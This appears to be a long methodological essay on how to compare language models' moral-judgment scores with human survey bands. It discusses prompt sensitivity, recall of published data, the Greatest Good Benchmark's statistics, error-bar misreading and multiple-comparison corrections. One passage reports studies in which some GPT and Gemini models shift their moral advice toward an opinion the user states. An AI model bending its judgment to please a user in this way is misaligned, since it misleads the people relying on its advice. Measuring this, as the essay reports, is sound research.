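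### How far wording moves the answer

The driverless-car study by Oh and Demberg shows that trivial changes in how a dilemma is presented can change a model's choice. Llama-3.1-70B was the steadiest of the four models they tested this way, yet renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20 percent of its choices, and swapping the two "Case" labels changed 37 percent. It made the same choice in all 16 formats in only 13 percent of the dilemmas. These figures include some run-to-run noise, because the temperature was 0.6, and the models are from 2023 and 2024. Presentation seems to matter most where a model has no strong preference. Llama's choices were unstable in an average of 16 percent of comparisons when the outcomes differed only in whether people or pets survived, against 70 percent when they differed only in the victims' gender.

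Oh and Demberg also found that poor balancing can make a model seem to have a moral preference it doesn't have. In about three quarters of the pets-versus-people dilemmas that Takemoto's original program generated, "Case 1" was the option that spared the pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to value pets above people.

An opposite bias can arise with yes-or-no questions. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models answer "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes". Asking each question in two opposite wordings and averaging the results would reduce the effect on the score.

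Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5 percent of the models' verdicts, no more than the 8.3 percent that changed when the models were asked the same thing again. But retelling the conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent.

A plotted average reflects only the net shift, which can be much smaller than the share of answers that change. When the explanation came first, the proportion of verdicts that blamed one party alone fell from 71.0 to 67.2 percent, or about 4 points. With the instructions in the system prompt, it was 78.8 percent. The two alternative prompts differ by almost 12 points, slightly more than the ±10 of a human band from 100 people who split evenly. With 25 people and a band of ±18, the difference would be easy to miss.

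Newer models have similar problems. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro or the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on a dilemma, giving one reason for an action and one against. Reversing the order of the reasons reversed the advice in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model, and splitting them across two messages instead of one reversed it in 10 to 24 percent. The models ran at temperature 0, so an uncertainty estimate based on repeated calls would have been close to zero.

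The order of the reasons had a significant average effect only when they arrived in separate messages, where the models leaned towards the more recent one. A survey item in a single message may therefore give a fairly stable average even if some individual answers flip. Irrelevant remarks about the weather made no difference.

Tennant and colleagues also found that when the user stated an opinion at the start, the GPT and Gemini models moved towards it by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points on a scale from −1 to 1, while Claude showed no significant shift. The GPT and Gemini shifts would be 0.12 to 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. In the survey about lying, the largest could move a model from the centre of a 100-person band (±0.30) to outside it, and the smallest would do the same for a 1,000-person band (±0.09). Few surveys state the questioner's opinion, so this goes beyond a change of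 wording, but it suggests how far one extra sentence can move a model's score.

### How much is the fault of the prompt?

Dillion and colleagues argue that part of the misfit between models and people comes from how researchers question the models. Their main evidence is that models came closer to the spread of human ratings when asked to forecast it than when asked the same question 500 times. They measured the misfit by total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to another rating to make two distributions identical. Averaged over four models, the distance was 0.61 with repeated answers and 0.33 with a distribution built from the models' forecasts of the average and standard deviation, so about a third of the answers would still have to move.

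The repeated prompt asked the model how ethical a scenario was, while the better prompts asked it to imagine a sample of human participants and estimate their ratings. A model can predict that people will disapprove of something without disapproving of it itself. The improved score therefore measures how well the model forecasts a survey, and it shouldn't appear on a plot of moral judgments as the model's own rating.

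Dillion and colleagues' second dataset, a survey of family values in 32 countries, helps separate the two changes. In that test, even the repeated prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected participant, so both methods asked about people's answers. For GPT-4.1, the distance for all countries together still fell from 0.52 to 0.13 when the prompt asked directly what share of people would choose each answer. The switch from the model's own view to a forecast therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

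Dillion and colleagues' reply on wording is more mixed. A 2025 study by Schröder and others changed the meaning of 30 published scenarios while keeping the wording similar, and found that models matched people less well on the new versions. Dillion and colleagues noticed that some of these made little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and asked people how confusing they were. In their analysis, the models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the altered scenarios, on a scale from −4 to 4. After they adjusted for confusion and for the spread of human ratings, the gap was 0.44 points and no longer statistically significant. But its 95 percent interval, from −0.21 to 1.08, reaches the original gap, so the result is largely inconclusive.

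The paper's own 72 rewritten scenarios, which people found clearer, provide a better argument. The models' error was only 0.08 points larger on these than on the originals (interval −0.04 to 0.20).

A model's stated confidence in its rating didn't reliably predict how close the rating was to the human average, and for GPT-4o-mini, higher confidence went with larger errors. Qwen-3-32B produced usable shares for only 81 of 144 scenarios. Dillion and colleagues didn't vary labels, option order or formatting, and they say their results don't address instability of that kind. Better prompts may reduce that instability, but this study provides no evidence that they do.

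### Judgment or recall

Many moral questionnaires have been online for years, along with papers that report how people answered them. The nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, for example, date from 2017. A model trained on such papers might score in the middle of the human band just by reproducing the published average.

A model's moral views all derive from human writing in some way, so its "own judgment" can't mean a judgment independent of people. It is more useful to ask whether the model needs to have seen an item's survey results to come close to the human score, or would come just as close on an item nobody had asked about before.

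New scenarios are the most direct test of whether models are recalling specific published averages. In Dillion and colleagues' study, the correlation between models' ratings and human averages was 0.97 to 0.98 for the 72 old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 for the 72 new ones. The somewhat lower correlations for the new scenarios are what we'd expect if recall helped a little. But the average error hardly grew, so recall probably explains only a small part of the fit. The new scenarios were still variations on old ones, so they don't test how the models would do on an unfamiliar kind of question.

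Another approach is to use human data that appeared after a model's training ended. The family-values data came out in August 2025, after the training cutoffs of GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The models' predictions of each country's average answers still correlated with the real ones, at 0.60 and 0.50. Their training data can't have included those results, but the survey was the fifth in a series, and the training data may well have included material about earlier ones. The correlations are lower than for the moral scenarios, but the questions and populations also differed, so the gap isn't evidence that recall inflated the scenario results.

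Schröder's design could be especially useful for detecting recall. If a few changed words reverse the meaning of a well-known scenario, people should move away from the old rating, while a model that relies on recall should stay near it. The 1.08-point gap is consistent with recall, but confusing sentences could also produce it. Repeating the test with altered scenarios that people find clear would help distinguish the two explanations.

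Researchers can also ask a model for an item's published average and standard deviation. If it can give them to two decimal places, its closeness to people on that item is weak evidence of similar judgment. If it can't, recall is less likely but still possible, since training on a number may influence an answer even when the model can't quote it. It also helps to compare the model's own rating with its forecast of the human average, preferably in separate sessions. If the two differ substantially, the model is not simply giving the human average as its own view. If they are always the same, it may be doing so, or it may just agree with people.

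The safest option is to write new items, but then no published human average exists, and researchers have to survey people again.

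## What a score inside or outside the band shows

The Greatest Good Benchmark tests language models with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. It is useful for working out what a human band shows because Marraffini and colleagues, who presented it at a conference in November 2024, published the average and standard deviation behind most of their scores. The 15 models they tested, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B, are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

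### How the benchmark works

The scale gives two scores. Five of its nine statements measure impartial beneficence, the view that we should promote everyone's good equally, even at great personal sacrifice. One is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for the greater good, for example by torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Kahane and colleagues found that the two scores are only weakly related in the general public (a correlation of 0.14), so a single overall score would lose a lot of information.

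Marraffini and colleagues asked for each rating with six different prompts. Two listed the options in words only, one from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree" and the other in reverse. The other four also numbered the options, combining both directions of numbering with both listing orders. Averaging the ratings therefore cancels much of any bias towards high numbers or the first option. A preliminary test with GPT-3.5 on one statement had shown that the choice of prompt made a significant difference.

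Each model copied out the statement, reasoned about it and then gave its rating, at a temperature of 0.5. Nine statements, six prompts and ten runs gave 540 answers per model, 300 on beneficence and 240 on harm. GPT-3.5 converted the replies into numbers and coded refusals as 0. Including these zeros would have lowered the averages, but the paper doesn't state whether they were included.

Fifteen models with two scores each should give 30 averages, but Marraffini and colleagues discarded five because the answers behind them varied too much. Some models strongly agreed with a statement in one answer and strongly disagreed with it in another. The cut-off was a judgment by eye from a histogram. These are the remaining 25 averages:

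| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Falcon 40B | – | – |
| Falcon 7B | 5.84 | – |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.49 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
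| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 | 2.11 |
| Yi-34B | 4.63 | – |
| Yi-6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| **282 people** | **3.65** (SD 1.20) | **3.31** (SD 1.22) |

The human figures come from Kahane and colleagues, who recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded 18 who failed an attention check or didn't finish. Of the remaining 282, four in five had attended college or other higher education, and the average age of the group was 39.

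Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most of the models endorse impartial beneficence much more than people do, and reject instrumental harm more strongly. To check that this didn't depend on the original nine statements, they had GPT-4 write new ones and kept 90 after three experts in utilitarianism had reviewed them. They tested nine of the models on these and could rule out a shift of more than one point in 17 of 18 comparisons. One point is a wide margin compared with a human band, however. Llama-3-70B's beneficence score, for example, rose from 4.01 to 4.48.

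No people rated the 90 new statements, so we don't know where a human band for them would lie. The statements are still useful for measuring agreement among models, which needs no human data. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses them to score how similar two AI agents' ratings are.

### Two out of 25, or 24 out of 25

The benchmark's plots show standard errors, but readers can calculate 95 percent bands from the table. For beneficence, the standard error is 1.20 / √282 ≈ 0.071, and the multiplier for 282 people is 1.97. The band extends 0.14 on each side of the average, from 3.51 to 3.79. The same calculation for harm gives a band from 3.17 to 3.45.

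Only two of the 25 model averages are inside the 95 percent bands, GPT-4's for beneficence (3.64) and Mistral 7B's for harm (3.22). Mistral 7B's beneficence score is almost two points too high. With bands of one standard error, as in the published plots, only GPT-4's beneficence score would be inside. Marraffini and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0, and the same two scores were inside the 95 percent bands.

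Replacing the standard error with the standard deviation gives an individual range for beneficence of 3.65 ± 1.96 × 1.20, or 1.30 to 6.00. The range for harm is 0.92 to 5.70, though the lower limit is effectively 1 because the scale starts there. All but one of the 25 averages are now inside, the exception being Gemma's 6.14 for beneficence.

Both counts are correct. The first is the number of models whose score could plausibly be the average of the population the 282 people came from. The second is the number whose score wouldn't be unusual for a single person. Gemini Pro 1.0's beneficence score of 5.82 is a very poor estimate of the human average, but 16 percent of the participants scored 5 or more, so 5.82 wouldn't be very unusual for one person.

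Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, in *Error bars in experimental biology*, call these two kinds of error bar inferential and descriptive. Only the inferential kind gets narrower as the sample grows.

Comparing a model with individuals is reasonable here because a person's score, like a model's, is an average over the five or four statements. The human standard deviations are not comparable with the models' own, which measure the spread of single answers. Single answers vary more than averages, so a model could have a larger published standard deviation than people without being more changeable.

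The second count is weak evidence that the models resemble people, because the models' scores can all fall inside such a wide range and still be distributed very differently from people's scores. Six of the 14 beneficence averages are 5 or higher, compared with 16 percent of people. Seven of the 11 harm averages are below 2.5, while we'd expect about a quarter of people to score that low if their scores follow a bell curve.

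### People outside the band

More than nine in ten of the people whose answers produced each band probably score outside it, so a score outside the band doesn't show that a model isn't human-like. Someone who rates five statements with whole numbers can only get an average that is a multiple of 0.2. The only multiple between 3.51 and 3.79 is 3.6, so a person is inside the beneficence band only if their five ratings add up to exactly 18. To be inside the harm band, their four ratings have to add up to exactly 13, for a score of 3.25. Assuming a bell curve again, about 7 percent of people would be inside the beneficence band and 8 percent inside the harm band.

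The averages of other human samples can be outside too. If Kahane and colleagues had surveyed another 282 people from the same population, the new average would have had about a one in six chance of missing the first sample's band, because chance affects both samples. (They did have an earlier survey of 960 people, whose averages of 3.75 and 3.37 are inside both bands.)

The average for a different population can fall further outside the band. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2021), in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, gave the scale to 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries. Marraffini and colleagues report averages from that study of 3.88 for beneficence, which is outside the band of 3.51 to 3.79, and 3.38 for harm, which is inside the band of 3.17 to 3.45. The two samples' beneficence averages differ by 0.23 points, more than three times the standard error of the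 difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The difference has many possible explanations. Of the 15,420 people, 14,443 came from Argentina, so the average mostly describes one country. The invitation went out on the social media accounts of two science outreach projects, whose followers may not be typical Argentines. The participants were younger on average (32, compared with 39), and they answered in Spanish after judging a trolley problem and five dilemmas about the pandemic.

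The timing, May 2020, is probably not the main reason. *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19* compared the same people's scores on the scale before and during the pandemic and found no significant change. Reading five pandemic dilemmas just before the questionnaire could still have affected people's answers.

Marraffini and colleagues describe the Latin American averages as very similar to those of the 282 people, which seems fair for a gap of 0.23 on a seven-point scale. But a model that scored 3.88 for beneficence, exactly the average of more than 15,000 people, would be outside the band, and many readers would conclude that it diverged from human morality.

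We could also use the Latin American sample as the reference. If individual scores varied about as much there, its bands would extend only 0.02 points on each side of 3.88 and 3.38. None of the 25 model averages would fall inside them, nor would either average of the 282 people.

### How the number of people changes the result

The size of the human sample affects the count even when the human averages stay the same. Suppose that Kahane and colleagues had found exactly the same averages and standard deviations with fewer or more participants:

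| People | Beneficence band | Harm band | Model averages inside, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.74 to 5.56 | 1.37 to 5.25 | 21 |
| 10 | 2.79 to 4.51 | 2.44 to 4.18 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.41 to 3.89 | 3.07 to 3.55 | 2 |
| 282 | 3.51 to 3.79 | 3.17 to 3.45 | 2 |
| 15,420 | 3.63 to 3.67 | 3.29 to 3.33 | 1 |

If the band came from only four people, almost every model would seem to match human judgment, including Llama-3-8B, whose beneficence score is 1.84 points too high. Even random ratings would average about 4.0 and fall inside both the four-person and ten-person bands. So a point inside a wide band, such as one based on the four graduate students in the human-rights study, is poor evidence that a model is close to people.

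A very large sample creates the opposite problem, because the band becomes so narrow that even a trivial gap falls outside it. Mistral 7B's harm score is only 0.09 below the human average, and raising one answer in eleven by a single point would close the gap. With a survey of 15,420 people, the score would still fall outside the band. The difference would probably be real, in that the population average isn't exactly 3.22, but it's hard to think of a use where it would matter.

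The band's width depends on the number of participants and the spread of their answers, so it doesn't show how large a gap matters. Researchers have to decide that separately, by setting an equivalence margin before they see the data. One rough guide is the gap of 0.23 between the two human samples, since it would be odd to hold models to a stricter standard than other groups of people. The two scores inside the 95 percent bands are also the only two within 0.23 of the 282 people's averages, so the benchmark's main finding doesn't depend on an unreasonably narrow band. Thirteen of the 25 model averages differ from the human average by more than one point, over four times the gap between the human samples.

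### Outside the band, but without a star

Marraffini and colleagues put stars beside the model averages that differed significantly from the human average. Llama-3-70B's beneficence score of 4.01 has no star, although it is clearly outside the band of 3.51 to 3.79. These results can be consistent, because the band includes only the uncertainty in the human average, and the model's average is uncertain too.

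If h is the standard error of the human average and m that of the model's, the difference between them is significant at the usual level when

gap > 1.96 × √(h² + m²)

The band reflects the standard error of the human mean but leaves out the standard error of the model's score. When the two standard errors are equal, the model's score differs significantly from the human mean only if the gap between them is about 1.4 times the distance from the centre of the band to its edge, so a score just outside the band doesn't differ significantly.

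For Llama, the gap is 0.36 and h is 0.071. Its answers have a standard deviation of 1.75. If all 300 were independent, m would be 1.75 / √300 ≈ 0.10 and the gap would be 2.9 times the combined standard error, a significant difference. But the answers came from 30 prompts with ten runs each, and runs of the same prompt tend to give similar answers. If the ten runs always agreed, the 300 answers would count as only 30 independent ones, m would be 0.32, and the gap would be just 1.1 times the combined standard error. The difference stops being significant when the answers count as fewer than about 107 independent ones.

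That calculation may favor the model too much. Some of the spread in Llama's answers comes from differences between the five statements, and people rated the same five. If the claim is only about these statements, that part of the spread shouldn't count as error, and m would be smaller. Checking this would require the individual answers, which Marraffini and colleagues have made public.

The model's own error probably doesn't explain the missing star, whether or not the omission is justified. The paper calls the test a t-test without giving its form or the number of answers used, but its appendix reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, a standard measure of how large a difference is. Each value equals the gap divided by the model's standard deviation. For Llama, that is 0.36 / 1.75 ≈ 0.21. This is the formula for comparing a set of answers with a fixed number, so the analysis seems to have treated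 the human average of 3.65 as exact.

A t-test of that kind would make Llama's score more significant. It also would not easily explain why GPT-3.5's harm score does have a star, since GPT-3.5's effect size is slightly smaller than Llama's (0.19) and its average comes from fewer answers.

The appendix also mentions the Wilcoxon test, which has its own effect size, the rank-biserial correlation. Scores with more stars always have higher values on this measure. The three scores without a star have the lowest values (0.51, 0.54 and, for Llama, 0.57), the two with one star come next (0.60 and 0.62), and so on up to four stars. So the published stars most likely come from the Wilcoxon test.

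The Wilcoxon test compares a set of answers with a fixed number by ranking the answers by their distance from it, then checking whether the answers above it or below it have the higher ranks overall. An extreme answer gets a high rank, but its exact distance doesn't matter beyond that. A minority of very high ratings can therefore pull an average well above 3.65 while the ranks remain nearly balanced, which may be what happened with Llama. Marraffini and colleagues report that the two tests gave very similar results, but Llama's score may be one of the few where they differ.

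The opposite disagreement occurs in the run at temperature 0. GPT-4's beneficence score is 3.77, just inside the band, but it has a star. If the human average were known to be exactly 3.65, 300 independent answers with GPT-4's small standard deviation of 0.82 would be enough to show a difference. Once we allow for the error in the human average, however, the gap is only 1.4 times the combined standard error and is no longer significant, so the band is a better guide here than the star.

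### How readers misread these plots

Most readers will look at the plot instead of doing this arithmetic, and there is good evidence that people, including researchers, misread such plots.

In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia and colleagues recruited authors of journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine. Each saw a figure with two averages and their error bars, and adjusted it until the averages seemed just significantly different. The 473 responses suggested that many of these researchers had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance and didn't adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard errors.

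Two independent averages with equal standard errors differ significantly when they are about 2.8 standard errors apart. At that distance, their 95 percent intervals still overlap by more than half of one arm, while bars of one standard error have a gap between them. A reader who takes a gap between the bars as the test of significance will therefore be too strict with 95 percent intervals and too lenient with standard-error bars. Neither kind of comparison works for a plot that shows a band for humans but only points for the models, because the models' error is missing.

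Readers also have to find out what the error bars show. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of 2012 articles in *Nature Methods*. In those articles, 49 percent of the error bars showed standard errors, 42 percent showed standard deviations, and 5 percent had no explanation. Only one set of bars showed a 95 percent confidence interval.

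Hofman and colleagues also ran experiments on how people confuse an average with the individual values behind it. They asked online workers to imagine a contest in which whoever slides a boulder farther across the ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". A standard boulder slides 100 metres on average, and a better one, which the player can rent, averages 104. Individual slides vary with a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the better boulder wins only 57 percent of the time.

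Some participants saw a graph with 95 percent confidence intervals for the two averages, which extended about 1 metre each way because they were based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. Others saw a graph with ranges for individual slides, which extended 30 metres each way. Both graphs were accurate, but the boulders looked completely different in the first and almost the same in the second. Of 2,351 participants, 1,743 passed an attention check. Those who saw the confidence intervals were willing to pay more for the better boulder and overestimated its advantage more.

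In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues redrew the confidence intervals on the wider axis used for individual slides. This reduced the error, but people still did better with the individual ranges or with an animation of single slides. The participants in both experiments were members of the public, but specialists may not do better. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments in which participants saw the same scientific findings with different kinds of uncertainty shown. The experiments showed that the usual focus on the precision of an estimate can cause sizable misperceptions, and that even experts confuse this precision with the variation in individual outcomes.

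Readers can easily make the same mistake with a human band, although none of these experiments used plots of language models. Llama's beneficence score is two and a half times as far from the human average as the band's edge, which looks like a large difference on a plot. But 35 percent of the 282 people scored above 4, so about a third of them endorsed impartial beneficence at least as strongly as Llama did.

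The line for the human average may mislead readers slightly more. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested four ways of showing uncertainty, each with and without the averages marked, because readers may judge an effect by the visual distance between averages and overlook the uncertainty. Adding the averages biased people's estimates and decisions only a little, so removing the line probably wouldn't help much. It would be more useful to draw the individual range as a second, paler strip behind the band and label both.

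### When the band is a fair first check

The band is still useful despite these problems. In *Inference by Eye*, Cumming and Finch (2005) welcome the wider use of confidence intervals in psychology, though they acknowledge that psychologists may not understand them well. They first advise readers to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest. If that effect is the gap between a model and the population average, the best interval is one around the gap itself, like those Kirgis plots. An interval around the human average is the next best choice, and it is nearly as good when the model's own error is small.

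A researcher might want to save money by asking a model for the average answer to a survey instead of surveying people. The model's answer then needs to be close to the human average, whether or not it could pass for one respondent's answer. Gemini Pro 1.0's beneficence score is 2.17 points too high for the average but still within the individual range. It falls outside the band, so the band is the right test for this use.

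In the benchmark, 13 model averages are easy to judge because they are more than a point from the human average, and no plausible allowance for model error or for differences between human samples would close that gap. Four others outside the band are harder to judge because they are less than half a point from the human average: Llama's beneficence score and the harm scores of GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Yi-6B. For those, a researcher needs to test the difference itself, with the model's error included.

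## Many models against one small human sample

Marraffini and colleagues based their human averages on 282 people. Many studies compare just as many models with far fewer people. A smaller sample makes the confidence interval wider and its centre less reliable, and each additional model adds another chance of a wrong verdict.

### The same scores with fewer people

Marraffini and colleagues published 14 model scores for beneficence. If the human average stays at 3.65 and the standard deviation at 1.20, surveying a few more or fewer people can change how many of those scores fall inside the human confidence interval.

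| People | Multiplier t | Band | Models inside, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 282 | 1.97 | 3.51 to 3.79 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.06 | 3.155 to 4.145 | 2 |
| 19 | 2.10 | 3.07 to 4.23 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.79 to 4.51 | 6 |

With 25 people, Llama-3-70B joins GPT-4 inside the human confidence interval, and Gemini Pro 1.5 misses it by 0.005 points. If six of them dropped out, Gemini Pro 1.5, Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral would also fall inside.

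The models' answers are identical in every row, so the count depends on the survey as much as on the models. A headline such as "six of 14 models judge as people do" means little without the number of people surveyed, and researchers can't compare such counts between studies with different human samples. Using this count also gives a team that hopes to find human-like models an incentive to survey fewer people.

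The table makes small surveys look more reliable than they are in one respect, because it holds the human average at 3.65. The average of 25 people has a standard error of 0.24. If it came out one standard error low, at 3.41, the band would contain GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus. If it came out one standard error high, at 3.89, the band would contain GPT-4, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral. Three models would match people in each survey, but only GPT-4 would match in both.

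### How often a human-like model falls outside

If a model's true average equaled the human population's average and its score had no noise, the score would fall outside the band only when the band missed the population average, which happens 5 percent of the time.

Real scores do have noise. With h and m again the standard errors of the human average and the model's score, the gap has a standard error of √(h² + m²), but the edge of the band is only 1.96 × h from its centre. The chance of a false divergence is therefore the chance that a standard normal variable is further from zero than

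1.96 / √(1 + (m/h)²)

When the two errors are equal, this is 1.96 / √2 ≈ 1.39, and the chance is 16.6 percent. Cumming (2006), in *Understanding Replication*, gives the same figure for repeated surveys of people. Cumming and several colleagues worked out that, on average, a 95 percent interval captures 83.4 percent of the means from exact repeats of a study, missing the other 16.6 percent. In an online study of published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine, most seemed to expect it to capture about 95 percent.

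| Model's error compared with the human average's | Chance of false divergence | Expected among 20 models | Expected among 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Half as large | 8% | 1.6 | 4 |
| Equal | 17% | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Twice as large | 38% | 7.6 | 19 |

These figures are calculated with the multiplier of 1.96, which applies to large human samples, but they don't change much for small ones. With 20 people, Cumming's capture rate rises only to 84.5 percent.

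The bottom row is realistic. Depending on how far repeated runs count as independent, the standard error of Llama-3-70B's beneficence score is between 0.10 and 0.32, or 1.4 to 4.5 times that of the 282 people's average. Even if Llama's true average were exactly human, its score would miss the band between 26 and 67 percent of the time. (These chances would be lower if the claim were only about the five original statements.)

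A smaller human sample reduces the risk of false divergence, because h grows and m/h shrinks, but only by widening the band.

### One unlucky sample

The expected numbers are averages over many imaginary studies, and the false divergences are not spread evenly across them. Each study compares all its models with the same human average, so if that average is too low, it is too low for every model.

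The extreme case is 20 models with no noise whose true averages all equal the true human average, so they all have the same score. In 95 percent of studies none of them falls outside the human confidence interval, and in the other 5 percent all 20 do, which makes the expected number of false divergences one per study.

If the models' errors are as large as the human sample's error, the pattern is less extreme but still strong. When the human average matches the population average exactly, each model has a 5 percent chance of falling outside the human confidence interval, and we'd expect one false divergence among 20 models. When the human average is off by one standard error, we'd expect more than three. When it is off by two, the chance is 52 percent for each model, so about ten would fall outside, nearly all on the same side. Anyone who saw that plot would probably conclude that language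 models share a moral bias.

Cumming found this skew in the capture rates too. The average is 83.4 percent but the median is 89.6 percent, because a minority of intervals capture far fewer repeat averages than the rest. The one interval in 20 that misses the population average captures less than half of the repeat averages. A researcher with a single human sample can't tell whether its interval is one of that minority.

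Surveying more people or adding a second human sample would make the comparison more reliable. Testing more models would not, because each one is compared with the same human average. Kirgis, who compared 21 models with one sample of Americans, describes the single sample as a limitation and suggests that future studies combine several.

### Dunnett's test

Statisticians worked on this problem long before language models, because experiments often compare several treatments with one untreated control group. The standard method comes from Dunnett (1955), in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*. For each comparison group i, here a model, the researcher calculates

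t = (group's average − control's average) / (s × √(1/nᵢ + 1/n₀))

where nᵢ is the size of the comparison group, n₀ is the size of the control group, here the people, and s is a standard deviation estimated from all the groups together. This is close to an ordinary t-test. The difference is in the critical value that t has to exceed, which Dunnett set so that the chance of even one false difference in the whole study is 5 percent. As the online statistics tutorial *Comparing Means with a Control* explains, the test is also more powerful than methods that compare every group with every other group, since it spends nothing on comparisons between two treatments.

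The critical value depends on how strongly the comparisons are correlated. Suppose all groups have n members and the same variance σ². Each group's average has variance σ²/n, so the difference between a model's average and the human average has variance 2σ²/n. Any two of these differences share the human average, so their covariance is σ²/n and their correlation is (σ²/n) / (2σ²/n) = ½.

With large samples and a correlation of one half, the critical value for Dunnett's method is about 2.91 for 20 models and 3.13 for 50, compared with 1.96 for a single model. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons and ignores the correlation, needs 3.02 and 3.29, so the gain from Dunnett's method is modest. Even with Dunnett's method, in the 5 percent of studies with at least one error, the conclusions about several models may be wrong at once.

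### How large the human group should be

The control group takes part in every comparison, so it makes sense to give it more members. Dunnett's rule is that the control group should be √k times as large as each of the k comparison groups. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, gives the example of four treatments, where the control group should be twice as large as each treatment group.

The rule, which Dunnett didn't prove, follows from minimising 1/n + 1/n₀ when the total number of observations, n₀ + k × n, is fixed. Moving k observations from the control group to the k comparison groups, one to each, reduces 1/n by about 1/n² and increases 1/n₀ by about k/n₀². At the best allocation the two changes are equal, so n₀² = k × n², or n₀ = √k × n.

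With 20 comparison groups, one control group and 2,100 observations, equal groups would have 100 members each. The rule gives about 384 to the control group and 86 to each of the others, which makes the standard error of every comparison about 16 percent smaller. It also lowers the correlation between comparisons from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + √20) ≈ 0.18, so a chance error in the control group affects the comparisons less.

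The rule makes sense if the comparison groups consist of patients or plots of land. It fails for language models because repeated runs of a model are not like additional people. If researchers call each of 20 models 300 times, they need 1,342 people under the rule. If they call each model 10,000 times, they need almost 45,000 people, although they learn very little from the extra calls. In the earlier example, scores varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.4. With a single wording, going from 300 to 10,000 calls reduces the model's standard error only from 0.41 to 0.40.

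*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated calls can add little information. Models judged ten times whether each answer was correct, and the ten ratings carried as much information as between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most strongly correlated ratings, going from 10 to 20 ratings raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

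The rule also treats every observation as equally expensive, but a model call usually costs far less than a survey participant. A better plan is to use enough calls and wordings to make the models' errors small compared with the error from the human sample, and then survey as many people as the budget allows.

Under that plan, the correlation of one half no longer applies either. For equally noisy models, the correlation is h² / (h² + m²), which approaches 1 as the models' errors shrink. At a correlation of 1, the comparisons are either all right or all wrong, so there is effectively only one chance of error and no correction is necessary. Dunnett's usual critical value would then be too strict. The pooled standard deviation in Dunnett's test can also be a problem. In the Greatest Good Benchmark, for example, it would mix the spread of people's averages over several statements with the spread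 of models' single answers.

### Corrections make closeness easier to claim

Dunnett's test and the Bonferroni correction both require a larger gap before declaring a difference, which lowers the risk of finding one where none exists. On a plot, this means a wider band. A wider band is the cautious choice for researchers who want to show that models differ from people, but it makes it easier to claim that models are close to people.

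With 25 people and 14 models, the Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier from 2.06 to 3.23. The beneficence band then extends from 2.875 to 4.425 and contains five models instead of two. Claude 3 Haiku, at 4.43, is just outside. But if the researchers had tested 50 models, the multiplier would be 3.75, the band would reach 4.55, and Haiku would be inside it, even with the same answers from Haiku and the people.

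The correction also makes it harder to detect models that really do differ from people. Suppose a model's true average is half a point above the human one, its own score has no noise, and we know the standard deviation of human answers is 1.20. With 25 people, the model has a 45 percent chance of being inside the ordinary band. A Bonferroni correction for 20 models raises that chance to 83 percent, so a study of 20 such models would on average place about 17 of them inside the corrected band.

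Some researchers prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among the differences they report. This is less strict than Bonferroni when there are many real differences, but it also protects only against reporting differences that aren't real. To claim that a model is close to the human result, researchers need an equivalence test, which requires them to show that the gap is smaller than a margin set in advance.

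### Many questions as well as many models

Testing each question separately quickly increases the number of comparisons. Kirgis used 116 short descriptions of moral violations, so comparing each of his 21 models with people on every description would take 2,436 tests. Even if every model had the same true averages as people, about 120 of those tests would show a difference at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and about 400 at 17 percent.

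Kirgis avoided most of this problem by averaging results within each type of violation, such as disloyalty or unfairness, and across each company's models. His main plot compares six companies' models with people on seven types of violation. If each of these 42 comparisons has a 5 percent chance of showing a false difference, we'd expect about two false differences.

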